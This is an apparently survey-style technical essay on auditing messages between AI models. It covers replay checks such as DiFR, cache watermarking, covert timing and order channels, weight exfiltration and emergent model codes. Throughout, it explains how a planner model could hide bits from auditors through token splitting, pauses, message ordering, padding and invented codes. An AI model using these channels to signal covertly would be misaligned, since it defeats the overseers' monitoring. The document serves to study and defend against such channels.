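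If the executor receives text and runs its own tokenizer, a text log contains everything it received. But two copies of the same model can pass token numbers directly. The executor may then respond to how the text was split into tokens, which the text log doesn't show, and the planner could send a hidden bit by choosing whether to write "nobody" as one token or as "no" plus "body". In either case, an auditor needs the original token numbers to check whether the planner wrote a message.

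Code numbers don't have this problem, but their names might. The string that Ramji and colleagues' model wrote about the car includes the codes A, C and AC. If the logging software left out the commas, an auditor couldn't tell whether "AC" was one code or two.

### When the token numbers are the whole message

The token numbers are a complete record of the message only if the executor computes its own hidden states from them. If the planner also sends its KV cache to avoid this computation, the executor uses values that the token log doesn't record.

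*KVMARK* describes a system by Brito and Baquero in which a specialist model sends a coordinator a short text and, separately, its full cache. An attacker can alter the cache without touching the text, and an auditor who reads only the text would see nothing wrong. The coordinator did depend on the cache, since removing one specialist's hidden state made nearly half of the correct answers fail. A log of discrete codes would be just as incomplete if a cache were sent with them.

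### Why a rerun can give different tokens

With the prompt and the message in the log, the auditor can try to reproduce the message. But outputs can vary between reruns even under greedy decoding, which removes random sampling by always picking the token with the highest score. *DiFR* cites a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times under greedy decoding and gave 80 different outputs. An auditor who replays the executor with an edited message also needs to know how much reruns vary without the edit.

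Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model adds up thousands of products to get each number in a hidden state, and adding them in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

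The order depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing at once. On a busy server, each core of the graphics processor can compute a whole sum. When there are few requests, the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy, then combine the partial results. Other people's requests therefore affect how the server rounds the planner's numbers.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's output can differ between runs because the number of requests processed together varies. A common explanation had been that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the programs that run a language model normally fix the order of operations for a given batch. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, it got bit-for-bit identical results. An auditor who reruns the planner on an otherwise idle machine probably won't match the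 original number of requests.

These errors rarely change a token, because they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, first running the requests one at a time and then on a server handling other requests. In most cases, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that they quickly diverged, because each new token depends on the ones before it. An auditor who compares only the finished texts could mistake the effect of one near-tie for the output of a different model.

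### Making reruns exact

One fix is to use batch-invariant kernels, which are programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 runs gave the same output, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's community forum. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding them to SGLang, an open-source inference system.

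The kernels slow the server because they skip some of the usual optimizations. Gond and colleagues found that they cut SGLang's throughput by 24 to 36 percent when it processed large sets of requests. A single request that needs exactness also slows every other request in its batch. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, making one of them reproducible cut the server's total output from 931 tokens per second to 415.

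LLM-42 lets the server write tokens in the usual fast way, then checks them by recomputing a fixed number of recent tokens in one pass. Because the pass always has the same size, it always adds in the same order. If the recomputed tokens match, the server releases them. If one differs, the server keeps the tokens before it, uses the recomputed token in its place, and continues from there. With one reproducible request out of 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be reproducible, it redid at most 11 percent of tokens in any of eight workloads.

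LLM-42 also replaces the KV cache with the one from the checking pass, even when all the tokens match, because the fast pass may have left small differences in the cache that could change a later token. Two runs can therefore have produced the same tokens so far and still have different internal states.

Exact reruns work for vectors as well. *DiFR* notes that if the model, software and type of processor all match, batch-invariant kernels let an auditor check a model's raw scores for exact equality. The same applies to the hidden states from which the model computes the scores, so the auditor could recompute the planner's 64 vectors and expect identical bits. Tokens have the advantage in replay when the auditor has different hardware or software, as an outside auditor often will.

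### Checking tokens with a shared seed

Most systems don't use greedy decoding, so the auditor also has to reproduce the random draws. Many inference systems draw a token by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The noise comes from a random-number generator, and anyone who knows the generator's starting number, or seed, can produce the same noise.

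*DiFR* uses this in a method called Token-DiFR:

1. The auditor runs the logged prompt and message through a trusted copy of the planner in a single pass. This gives a score ℓᵢ for every possible token at each position.
2. From the shared seed, the auditor generates the noise gᵢ that the planner should have used.
3. The auditor computes zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ for each token, where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The token with the highest total, t̂, is the one the planner should have written.
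4. If the log has a different token, t\*, the auditor records the gap δ = z(t̂) − z(t\*), up to a fixed maximum. If the tokens match, the gap is zero.
5. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

Suppose "kitchen" has a probability of 0.6 and "hall" 0.3, as in the earlier example, and the temperature is 1. Their scores are −0.51 and −1.20, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the result. If the seed gives noise of 0.2 for "kitchen" and 1.5 for "hall", the totals are −0.31 and 0.30, so the planner should have written "hall". If the log has "kitchen", the gap is 0.61, which is probably too large for rounding to explain, since rounding errors usually produce much smaller gaps. The auditor supplies the logged tokens at every position, so one mismatch doesn't cause others later in the log.

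*DiFR* reports that over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. This slightly overstates the result, since the rate across its honest setups ranged from 95 to 100 percent and was lowest when one model ran on different inference software. With the wrong seed, 76 to 85 percent of tokens still matched, because many tokens are so predictable that changing the seed doesn't change them. A high match rate is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor knows what rate to expect.

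The method was also tested on secretly compressed models. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 makes a model cheaper to run and changes its output slightly, and 92 to 93 percent of tokens still matched. But in batches of 300 tokens, or about five of the planner's messages, the compressed model had a larger average gap than an uncompressed one more than 99.9 percent of the time. A single 64-token message would be less reliable, since the figure was 87 percent at 30 tokens and 98 percent at 100. Smaller changes take far more tokens to detect. For one model on mixed hardware, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 gave a larger gap only 77 percent of the time, even with 10,000 tokens.

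A large gap doesn't show why the output differs. *DiFR* compared five companies' versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy. Two of the versions with larger gaps used an older prompt format, which probably accounted for much of the gap.

Token-DiFR should work as well for the 64 codes as for English, because it uses only the scores and the noise. The auditor needs the planner's weights, the seed and the exact sampling procedure, so only an auditor with the highest level of access can run this test. Cryptographic proofs could confirm a computation without a rerun, but *DiFR* cites a proving time of about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, a proof for the planner's message would take nearly two days.

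### Using replay against weight theft

Replay with a known seed also limits hidden signalling, because it leaves a sender few choices that could carry a hidden message. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, applied this to an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the model's weights in its replies. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, their check left the attacker less than 0.5 percent of the channel's capacity, with false alarms on under 1 percent of honest output. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of one.

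The attacker must not be able to choose the seed. Otherwise, a server could try about 1,000 seeds until one produced a message containing ten chosen bits, and that message would pass the check.

The check also assumes that the model itself is honest. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the check gives no protection if the model is intended to reveal the weights. Similarly, if training has taught the planner a private code, a faithful rerun will reproduce its coded messages and confirm that the planner wrote them.

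### Comparing recomputed vectors

An auditor can use a hash to check whether a logged message has changed since it was stored. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit number, and changing one bit of the file gives a different number. Hashing works on any kind of data, so the auditor can hash 64 vectors as easily as 64 tokens.

An auditor can't use a hash to check whether a recomputed vector is close to the logged one, because a rounding error in the last bit changes the hash as much as a different message would. Most rounding errors are too small to change which token scores highest, but some do change it. If 99 percent of tokens match and the mismatches are independent, nearly half of all 64-token messages contain at least one mismatch. The auditor therefore has to compare tokens one position at a time, allowing for near-ties, and compare vectors by distance.

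*DiFR* includes a method called Activation-DiFR, which compares short fingerprints of a model's hidden states. While the model runs, the operator multiplies a hidden state a by a random matrix P to get the fingerprint f = Pa, a short list of numbers. The auditor recomputes the hidden state, multiplies it by the same matrix to get f̂, and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a few numbers can stand in for the 4,096 in the hidden state. If the distance is larger than rounding alone would produce, the auditor investigates.

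Fingerprints of the hidden states detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed 300. When two models choose the same token despite having different scores, the difference shows in their hidden states but not in the token. Vectors are therefore much better evidence than tokens for checking which model did the computation.

For a text message, fingerprints show only that the hidden states fit the tokens, not that the model chose those tokens. A dishonest operator could write any message, run the honest model over it, and record the correct fingerprints. This is less of a problem for a channel like LatentMAS, where the planner computes each vector from the earlier ones without sampling tokens. An auditor who has the prompt and all 64 vectors could recompute each vector from the recorded ones before it, so that rounding errors don't build up over the message. None of these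 studies tested that procedure on messages between models.

The tolerance is the main drawback of using vectors. If the auditor has to accept any value for the last bit of each number, the planner's hidden states could carry 262,144 bits that the check can't rule out. Near-ties between tokens would leave room for far fewer, about five bits per message if Rinberg and colleagues' limit of 0.5 percent held for the planner's English. Short fingerprints make the problem worse for vectors, because a sender who knows the matrix can change a hidden state in directions that don't affect the fingerprint. An auditor with the full vectors can avoid this by choosing the matrix after the message is logged.

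### Protecting a cache in transit

An auditor may only need to know that nobody altered a message in transit, which doesn't require recomputing it. The sender can attach a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver can check the code before using the message. In *KVMARK*, Brito and Baquero did this for KV caches. Their check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered after sending. But a compromised sender can sign a harmful cache with its own key, and the check will accept it.

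*KVMARK* builds its protection into the key and value vectors themselves. A secret key determines which 16 of the 128 numbers in each vector to change, and assigns each a plus or minus sign. The sender adds a small amount to the numbers marked plus and subtracts it from those marked minus. A verifier with the secret key flips the sign of the numbers marked minus and averages all 16, so the small amounts add up while the ordinary values mostly cancel out. Without the secret key, the changes look like normal variation.

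In tests with four copies of Qwen3-4B passing caches down a chain, the verifier recognized all 1,500 genuine handoffs. Their lowest score was 0.291, and the highest score with a wrong key was 0.007. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 92.4 percent with the watermark and 92.0 percent without. Making the key also depend on the user's question reduced the success rate of attacks that reuse an old cache from 100 to 0.2 percent.

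The watermark only partly protects against a compromised sender, because each model has its own key and a compromised model can watermark whatever it sends. To catch some of these cases, *KVMARK* relies on checking earlier models' watermarks later in the chain. Tokens don't need a watermark for this purpose, since an ordinary signature protects them without changing the message.

### Spot checks of hashed records

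An auditor who can't store or replay everything can check a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for data centers under a future international agreement on AI. Devices on every cable into and out of the building would hash all the traffic. The auditor would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data for as long as the agreement required. The auditor could pick any hash and demand the data behind it. A separate facility would confirm that the data matched the hash and replay the computation, without showing the auditor any private content.

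If a fraction p of the records are false, the chance of finding at least one in k random checks is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, an auditor has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1 percent of records. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on total traffic. For the planner, 3,200 messages is about a third of one day's output, but the same number of checks would be enough for a whole year of messages.

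Hashing saves the most storage on large messages. A hash takes up 32 bytes and 64 codes take up 48, so the auditor saves little by keeping the hash instead of the codes. For a KV cache, the hash is almost 300,000 times smaller than the data. The operator still has to store the cache, and the replay still needs a tolerance unless the rerun is exact. Cankaya and colleagues leave the replay procedure to other work.

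The formula also assumes that the replay detects every false record it examines. Even if it does, spot checks are better suited to finding repeated cheating than a single bad message. If the planner sent one forged message in a year, 3,200 random checks would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of finding it.

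## Signals carried by timing, length and order

Even if every spot check succeeds and the auditor is confident that the log holds exactly the codes the planner wrote, the executor may have received more than the log contains. A list of code numbers leaves out when each code arrived, which codes arrived together, where one message ended and the next began, the order in which the messages were sent, and who received them. A signal carried by something other than the symbols themselves is called a side channel.

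The earlier limits on content leave out timing, order and choice of recipient, which can carry a lot of information. If the planner sends its 64 codes one at a time, it can pause or not pause at each of the 63 gaps, which adds 63 bits to the 384 in the codes. If it has ten messages for ten executors, it can send them in 10! different orders, which adds about 22 bits. If eight executors could all do the same job, choosing one adds 3 bits per message.

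Length is a partial exception, because a cap calculated for full-length messages almost covers shorter ones too. With 64 possible codes at each position, there are only about one sixty-third as many shorter messages as full-length ones. But people who can't read a message, including anyone watching encrypted traffic, can still see its length.

A rerun can reproduce the planner's codes but not reliably their original timing, which depended partly on how busy the server was. The auditor therefore can't easily tell a deliberate pause from a delay caused by the server.

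### From confinement to bits per second

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from leaking the data to the program's owner. Even with files and messages blocked, the program could encode data in the amount of the customer's bill, because the owner gets a copy. It could also vary how much it computes and uses the disk, and another program could detect the effect on the machine's speed. Lampson called channels like this covert, because nobody intended them to carry information at all. Noise slows such a channel but doesn't close it, since a sender can encode the data to survive the noise.

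Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything the program puts into these channels. For example, the customer would fix the bill by a published formula, and the operating system would hold the program to a set pace. This could be expensive, so Lampson also suggested limiting the channels' capacity if the customer could tolerate some leakage.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the computer security standard that the US Department of Defense issued in 1985, sets thresholds for that capacity. It classifies anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. Where possible, operators should be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. At one bit in ten seconds, a sender could leak 33 encryption keys a day.

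Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, explains how to estimate a channel's rate. In one example, two programs share a table of files with limited space. The sender fills the table to signal a 1 or frees a slot to signal a 0, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file. A simple estimate of the rate is

B = 1 / (T_r + T_s + 2T_cs)

T_s is the average time it takes to set the signal, T_r the time to read it, and T_cs the time the processor takes to switch between programs. If T_s is 3.05 milliseconds, T_r is 12.1 milliseconds and T_cs is 3 milliseconds, the rate is about 47 bits per second.

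If the planner can delay each of its 10,000 daily messages by one of 16 amounts that the executor can tell apart, it can send 4 bits per message, or an average of 0.46 bits per second. Under the 1985 guideline, that rate would usually be acceptable but should be audited.

Gligor describes three ways to deal with a known channel: eliminate it, slow it down, or audit it to deter people from using it. One system slowed timing channels by randomizing the clock that programs could see, which reduced the system's performance by 5 to 6 percent. Current US guidance continues this approach with a control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, that requires organizations to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, although it isn't in the low, moderate or high baseline.

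### What eavesdroppers learn from encrypted text

Side channels can also leak information by accident. Many AI services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words, but an encrypted packet is as long as its contents plus a constant, so a packet containing "kitchen" is three bytes longer than one containing "hall".

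McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could use this to identify the topic of a conversation. They sent each of 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions per model, trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, and tested them on versions of the question left out of training. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 percent if a classifier ranks every target conversation above all the others. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71 percent, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

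McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the target topic. For the same number of models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations without any false alarms. Their test data included at most 11,716 unrelated conversations, which is too few to show that there would be no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 could easily have made no mistakes in the test, yet at that error rate there would be at least five false alarms for every correct detection. McDonald and Bar Or recommend interpreting the projection conservatively.

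McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses, and how well they worked depended on the model. Their summary figures are for GPT-4o mini, which remained easy to attack:

- Adding random padding to each token reduced the score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent.
- Sending tokens in groups of five reduced it from 98.2 to 94.8 percent. For most of the other models they tried, groups of five or more removed most of the risk.
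- Inserting fake packets reduced it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. For two other models, it lowered the scores of classifiers that used only packet sizes by 17 to 18 points.

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. The OpenAI and Microsoft fixes add text of random length to each streamed piece. McDonald and Bar Or think the reduced accuracy probably no longer poses a practical risk with current techniques, though better classifiers could change that.

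A fix at one point in a system may not protect the next. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying language models and found full defenses in only one, the big vendors' own chat sites. If another company builds a chat page on a vendor's protected service, the page may still send the answer to the user one token at a time, without padding. The same could happen to a planner's message that passes through several servers on its way to the executor.

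In the six other arrangements, Zhang and colleagues' classifiers correctly identified a conversation's topic from ten medical or legal options 73 to 98 percent of the time. For some models, token grouping alone helped identify the topic. DeepSeek's model can produce several tokens at once when they are easy to predict, and the group sizes gave 73 percent accuracy on the medical topics. For GPT-4o, they gave 11 percent, about the same as guessing.

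They also tried to reconstruct whole conversations and reported an average success rate of 95 percent. This is much weaker evidence of a leak than the topic results. A reconstruction only had to be 50 percent similar to the original to count as a success. The medical prompts were so alike that the attack's starting examples already had a similarity in meaning of 0.94 to the real ones, and the finished reconstructions scored 0.94 to 0.96. On legal prompts, the score rose from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58.

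### Identifying a task without reading the messages

Communication between agents also has a pattern of who contacts whom. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, Dangol (2026) recorded 270 jobs that agents carried out using A2A, an open protocol for delegating tasks between agents. The agents were official samples that ran on OpenAI and Gemini models. The jobs were of nine types, and three different combinations of agents did each type. The resulting dataset, A2A-MetaTrace, contains each message's sender, receiver, time, length and direction, but not its content.

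From this metadata, a classifier identified the type of job 67 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. It was right 37 percent of the time when given only the first three-tenths of a job. But it recognized particular routines rather than the agents' goals. When Dangol tested it on combinations of agents that weren't in its training data, accuracy fell to 18 percent, and it never correctly identified seven of the nine job types. Agent traffic isn't unusually revealing, since the same method was 92 percent accurate on traffic between ordinary software services and 66 percent accurate on agent traffic.

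An auditor can also use the information that leaks to an eavesdropper. An auditor who can't interpret the 64 codes, or isn't allowed to read the messages, can still check whether a job logged as "find the mug" has the usual pattern of messages for that job. At 67 percent accuracy, the classifier would mislabel about a third of honest jobs, so a mismatch would be a poor reason to accuse anyone. It could still help the auditor decide which jobs to investigate first. If the system had never done a kind of job before, the auditor could learn almost nothing about its purpose from the pattern.

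To use this evidence, the auditor needs a log that records each message's time, boundaries, sender and receiver along with its tokens. The extra data takes up little space. For example, eight-byte timestamps for the planner's 10,000 daily messages take up 80 kilobytes.

### What it costs to hide the pattern

In a separate test, Dangol measured how much information each part of the metadata carried. The test used six types of simulated job, with message sizes and times from a real connection. A classifier that saw only the agents' identifiers recognized the job type every time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 84 percent from timing alone, 68 percent from message sizes, and 45 percent from the number and sequence of messages. Hiding any one of these made little difference, because the others still revealed the job type.

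The table shows how several defenses performed against a classifier trained on the protected traffic.

| Defense | Traffic compared with none | Jobs identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 times | 99% |
| Rounding message sizes up to a few standard sizes | 1.5 times | 99% |
| Adding bursts of dummy messages | 1.2 times | 98% |
| Fixed-size blocks on a schedule, with new identifiers for each job | 4.9 times | 37% |
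| A constant stream of identical blocks | 16.2 times | 23% |
| The same stream, with new identifiers for each job | 16.2 times | 17% |

The defenses with low overhead had almost no effect, and only the one with the highest overhead reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Sending the messages through Tor, which hides where traffic comes from, took 22 times as long and still left 98 percent of jobs identifiable. When only half of the agents' operators used the fourth defense in the table, the classifier was still right 91 percent of the time.

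Traffic can look uniform to outsiders and still let the planner signal to the executor. Suppose a gateway sends the executor one fixed-size block every eight seconds, using a dummy whenever the planner has nothing to send. An outsider sees a steady stream, but the executor can tell a dummy from a real message once it opens the block, so the planner can signal by choosing which slots to leave empty. With 10,800 slots in a day, this signal can carry at most 10,800 bits a day, or 0.125 bits per second. The schedule delays each message by up to eight seconds, or longer if messages form a queue.

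The gateway has to do the shaping itself, for the reason Lampson gave. If the planner controls its own padding and delays, it can use them to signal. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents in which a gateway outside the agent's control pads and paces everything the agent sends. The gateway can also log each message's original time and size before changing them, so the auditor can still see them when the executor and outsiders can't.

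### A gateway for a whole data center

Cankaya and colleagues worked out how many bits would remain after such shaping at the boundary of a data center. Their proposed device hashes the traffic and rewrites parts of each packet that a sender could use to hide data. It sets padding to zero and replaces fields that must be unpredictable with random numbers that the operator and auditor generate jointly, so neither can choose them.

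The device then holds packets and releases them in windows of 10 milliseconds. This destroys any signal in the exact gaps between packets, but a sender can still choose how many packets to put in each window. A connection carrying 100 gigabits per second can fit about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes into one window, so the count can carry log₂ 625,000, or about 19 bits. At 100 windows a second, the sender can transmit about 1,900 bits per second, 19 times the level the Defense Department called high in 1985. At that rate, Qwen3-8B's 16 gigabytes of weights would take about two years to send, but an encryption key would take less than a second.

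The order of packets can carry much more information, because the operator controls every connection leaving the building and can choose how to interleave them. If 1,000 connections each send one packet in a window, the packets can go out in 1,000! different orders, so the choice of order can encode about 8,500 bits per window. Cankaya and colleagues would have the device send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, in a standard order that the device assigns, so that the sender can't use either the count or the order to signal.

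A sender could still signal by opening and closing connections, or by faking failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 200,000 processors would have about 96 real hardware failures a day. If each one could cut off an answer at any of 8,000 points, the choice of point would carry about 13 bits, or roughly 1,000 bits a day in total. That is far below the government's threshold for auditing, but enough for nearly four encryption keys. The auditor could watch for an unusual failure rate, or the device could add fake failures of its own to mask the signal.

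These figures are calculations, and the complete design still needs empirical testing. They suggest timing wouldn't be the main weakness. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the choice of tokens could leak 40 million bits per second from the same data center at full capacity, based on the earlier finding that a sender can still transmit about 0.1 bits per token under replay.

### The same signals in vector channels

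Everything in A2A-MetaTrace's records exists for vector messages too. A planner that sends hidden states still chooses when to send them, in what order and to which executor, and it can signal through each choice in the same way. Replacing vectors with codes doesn't close any of these channels.

How much packet sizes reveal depends on the format. They reveal a lot about streamed text because English tokens have different numbers of letters. The 64 codes avoid this if the software stores each one in the same number of bits, and hidden states avoid it because each takes up 8,192 bytes. Text can avoid it too if the planner sends fixed-size token numbers. In all three formats, the total size still shows how many positions a message has, unless the gateway pads it.

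The larger difference is that vector traffic takes more resources to shape than text. The planner's English message is 192 bytes and fits in one ordinary 1,500-byte network packet. Its 64 hidden states need about 350 packets and its KV cache about 6,300, and each extra packet gives the sender another gap to vary unless the gateway controls the timing. Padding also adds more data. If a constant stream multiplied traffic by 16, as in Dangol's test, a day of English messages would grow from 1.9 to 31 megabytes, and a day of caches from 94 gigabytes to 1.5 terabytes. Dangol, Zhang and colleagues, and McDonald and Bar Or all measured text, so their results don't show how accurately a classifier would identify jobs from vector traffic.

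## Experiments in which models invent their own codes

Even complete records don't show an auditor what an invented code refers to. Researchers have worked on this problem since about 2017, when they began training deep neural networks to communicate in symbols of their own. They had a large advantage over most auditors because they chose the task and could see all of both models' inputs and actions.

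### The referential game

Much of this research uses a referential game, which descends from the signalling problems that David Lewis studied. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) describe a 2017 version in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. A sender network receives two photographs, such as a dog and a car, with one marked as the target. It sends one symbol from a fixed alphabet to a receiver network, which sees the same photographs in random order and picks one. If the receiver picks the target, both networks receive a reward, and training makes the choices that led to it more likely. The symbols have no assigned meaning when training starts.

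The networks learned to play well, but there was only mixed evidence that they had symbols for general concepts such as "dog". Another experiment that year allowed longer messages and gave more readable results. The message for a pizza was 5261 2250 5211, in which 5261 stood for food, 2250 for baked food and 5211 for pizza.

In 2018, Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the original game and tested the trained networks on blobs of random noise. The networks had trained only on pictures of objects from about 500 categories, yet they communicated about the noise nearly as well. Their symbols therefore can't have been names for kinds of object. The networks probably used them to compare simple visual properties, such as which picture was brighter in a certain area. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a strategy like this might need only two symbols.

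An auditor who had seen only the photographs could have compiled a plausible but wrong dictionary. A symbol for "brighter at the top" might turn up mostly with outdoor scenes, so the auditor might take it to mean "outdoors". The networks' success at the game would have seemed to confirm the dictionary. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) notes that most studies don't check whether agents that coordinate successfully interpret their symbols the same way.

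The networks' codes also differed from human language in other ways. People tend to use short words for common things, but in a 2019 experiment, networks gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. In another experiment, two agents had to choose the better of two tools for a fruit, and one knew about the fruit while the other knew about the tools. Each agent could play either role, but it used different codes for the same meanings depending on its role. An auditor might therefore need one dictionary for a planner's messages to an executor and another for the executor's replies.

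### Codes that work with only one partner

A dictionary may not carry over to another training run either. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained a simulated aerial observer to direct a ground vehicle. Only the observer could see which of four sectors contained the goal, and it could send one of four codes at each step. They repeated the training 25 times from different random starting points. Partners that had trained together succeeded 98 percent of the time, but pairs from different runs succeeded only 14 percent. The best scripted vehicle that received no messages succeeded 24 percent of the time.

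The runs had apparently divided up the situations in different ways. If they had only assigned the four codes to the four sectors in a different order, relabelling the codes should have closed the gap, but the best alignment that Chauhan and Bera could construct closed less than a quarter of it. An auditor who has worked out one planner's code may therefore have to start again after the developer retrains the planner.

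They also prove that, when bits are scarce, the best message depends on what would help the receiver choose its action, not on what the sender observed. A dictionary that matches each code to what the sender saw could therefore miss the code's meaning. For example, code 17 might mean "turn left now" in several situations that look nothing alike.

Some codes may not mean anything useful. In a second task, two robot arms moved an object together and only one arm knew the target. A hand-designed sender with four codes brought the success rate to 94 percent. A trained sender with the same four codes reached 56 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 49 percent achieved without messages. The trained sender's log would still contain codes for an auditor to interpret.

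### Finding rules automatically

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, wrote an algorithm that looks for a code's rules. They tested it on senders that described simple drawings of two shapes, such as a filled circle to the right of a cross. It works as follows:

1. Sort the messages into groups by some property of the drawings, such as the first shape.
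2. In each group, find the positions at which every message has the same symbol.
3. Record the symbols at those positions as a possible marker of the property. If several positions are constant, treat them as a combination.
4. Discard any position that has the same symbol in every group, since it can't distinguish between them.

One type of sender wrote messages of ten symbols, seven of which never changed. When the other three were 10-10-10, the two shapes were a filled square and a filled circle, but the message didn't show which shape was in which position. The algorithm found no rule for the shapes' relative position, so those senders probably weren't communicating it. That would help explain why receivers identified the right drawing only 24 percent of the time.

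This analysis depends on the symbols being discrete, because two hidden states would almost never match exactly. But the algorithm found the rule about filled shapes only because the researchers had included "both shapes are filled" in their list of properties. They also dropped any message that made up less than 15 percent of a sender's messages about a given combination of shapes, which an auditor looking for a rare instruction couldn't do.

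With photographs of people, animals and round objects, receivers picked the right image about 95 percent of the time. Yet how much two messages differed had almost no correlation with how much the labelled properties of their photographs differed. The algorithm still produced 12 to 25 rules per sender. For one sender, each rule linked a whole string of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding", so knowing one rule didn't help interpret the others. The networks communicated best in the setting where the human labels explained their messages least, perhaps because they used details nobody had labelled.

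### How a language model learned 64 codes

The 64 codes that Ramji and colleagues added to Qwen3-8B come from a current language model and a much harder task. They call the method Abstract Chain-of-Thought. The codes begin with random embedding rows, so the model has no reason to use them. Training gives it one in several stages:

1. The researchers take a problem with a solution in words and insert random codes between the solution and the final answer. While the model learns to produce the answer, the software hides the worded solution from it. The codes' positions can still draw on the solution, so anything the answer takes from it has to pass through the hidden states at those positions.
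2. They remove the worded solution. The model writes codes from the problem alone and learns to produce them followed by the correct answer.
3. They repeat both steps until they have done three rounds. After the first round, the model writes its own codes in step 1 too.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several strings of codes and answers for each problem, and another model scores the answers. Training makes the strings that led to better answers more likely.

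In the first round, the choice of codes was random, so the code numbers contained no information about the solution, and the hidden states at their positions carried all of that information. Later training lets the model put information into its choice of codes but doesn't force it to, so an auditor can't assume that the logged numbers contain everything the model worked out.

Ramji and colleagues report that the method uses up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens, but that figure is for the set of 500 mathematics problems and also counts the tokens in the answers. The reduction was about twofold on general instructions, fourfold on questions that require combining several facts, and 2.7-fold on the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics test. On the AIME, the model still wrote 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those could be codes, so at least 96 percent of the output was ordinary text.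 The model was probably still doing much of its reasoning on the hardest problems in words that an auditor could read.

### What a power law shows

After training, the model used one code, F, far more often than the rest. The code frequencies roughly followed a power law like that of English words, in which a symbol's frequency is proportional to a power of its rank. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned meaningful concepts and reuses them.

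A power law in code frequencies is weak evidence that the codes carry meaning. The frequencies would follow the same pattern if someone swapped the codes around, and a power law can arise without meaning. A person who hits 26 letter keys and a space bar at random will produce "words" whose frequencies roughly follow a power law, because each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides the frequency of each by 27.

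Ramji and colleagues' results also show that uneven use of the codes can develop even when they bring no benefit. The researchers trained one version by reinforcement learning alone, without the earlier stages. It too came to use some codes heavily and others very rarely, though its frequencies fit a power law less well. It scored 82.0 percent on the mathematics problems, compared with 82.4 percent for the original model without any codes.

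When the researchers shuffled each string of codes before the model answered, the model's score fell from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, close to the original model's score. Part of the drop may have occurred because shuffled strings were unfamiliar to the model, but the test still suggests that the order of the codes affects the answer, which frequencies alone can't show. The test doesn't identify what F stands for, and the researchers leave the study of individual concepts to future work.

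### Eight codes for a video model

*AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025) also reports a power law. (This is Liu Hung Ming of PARRAWA AI, not the author of the survey *Beyond Tokens*.) The agents communicate in codes they produce by vector quantization with a learned codebook. Liu built a "dictionary" that tracks how the codes relate to the agents' behavior.

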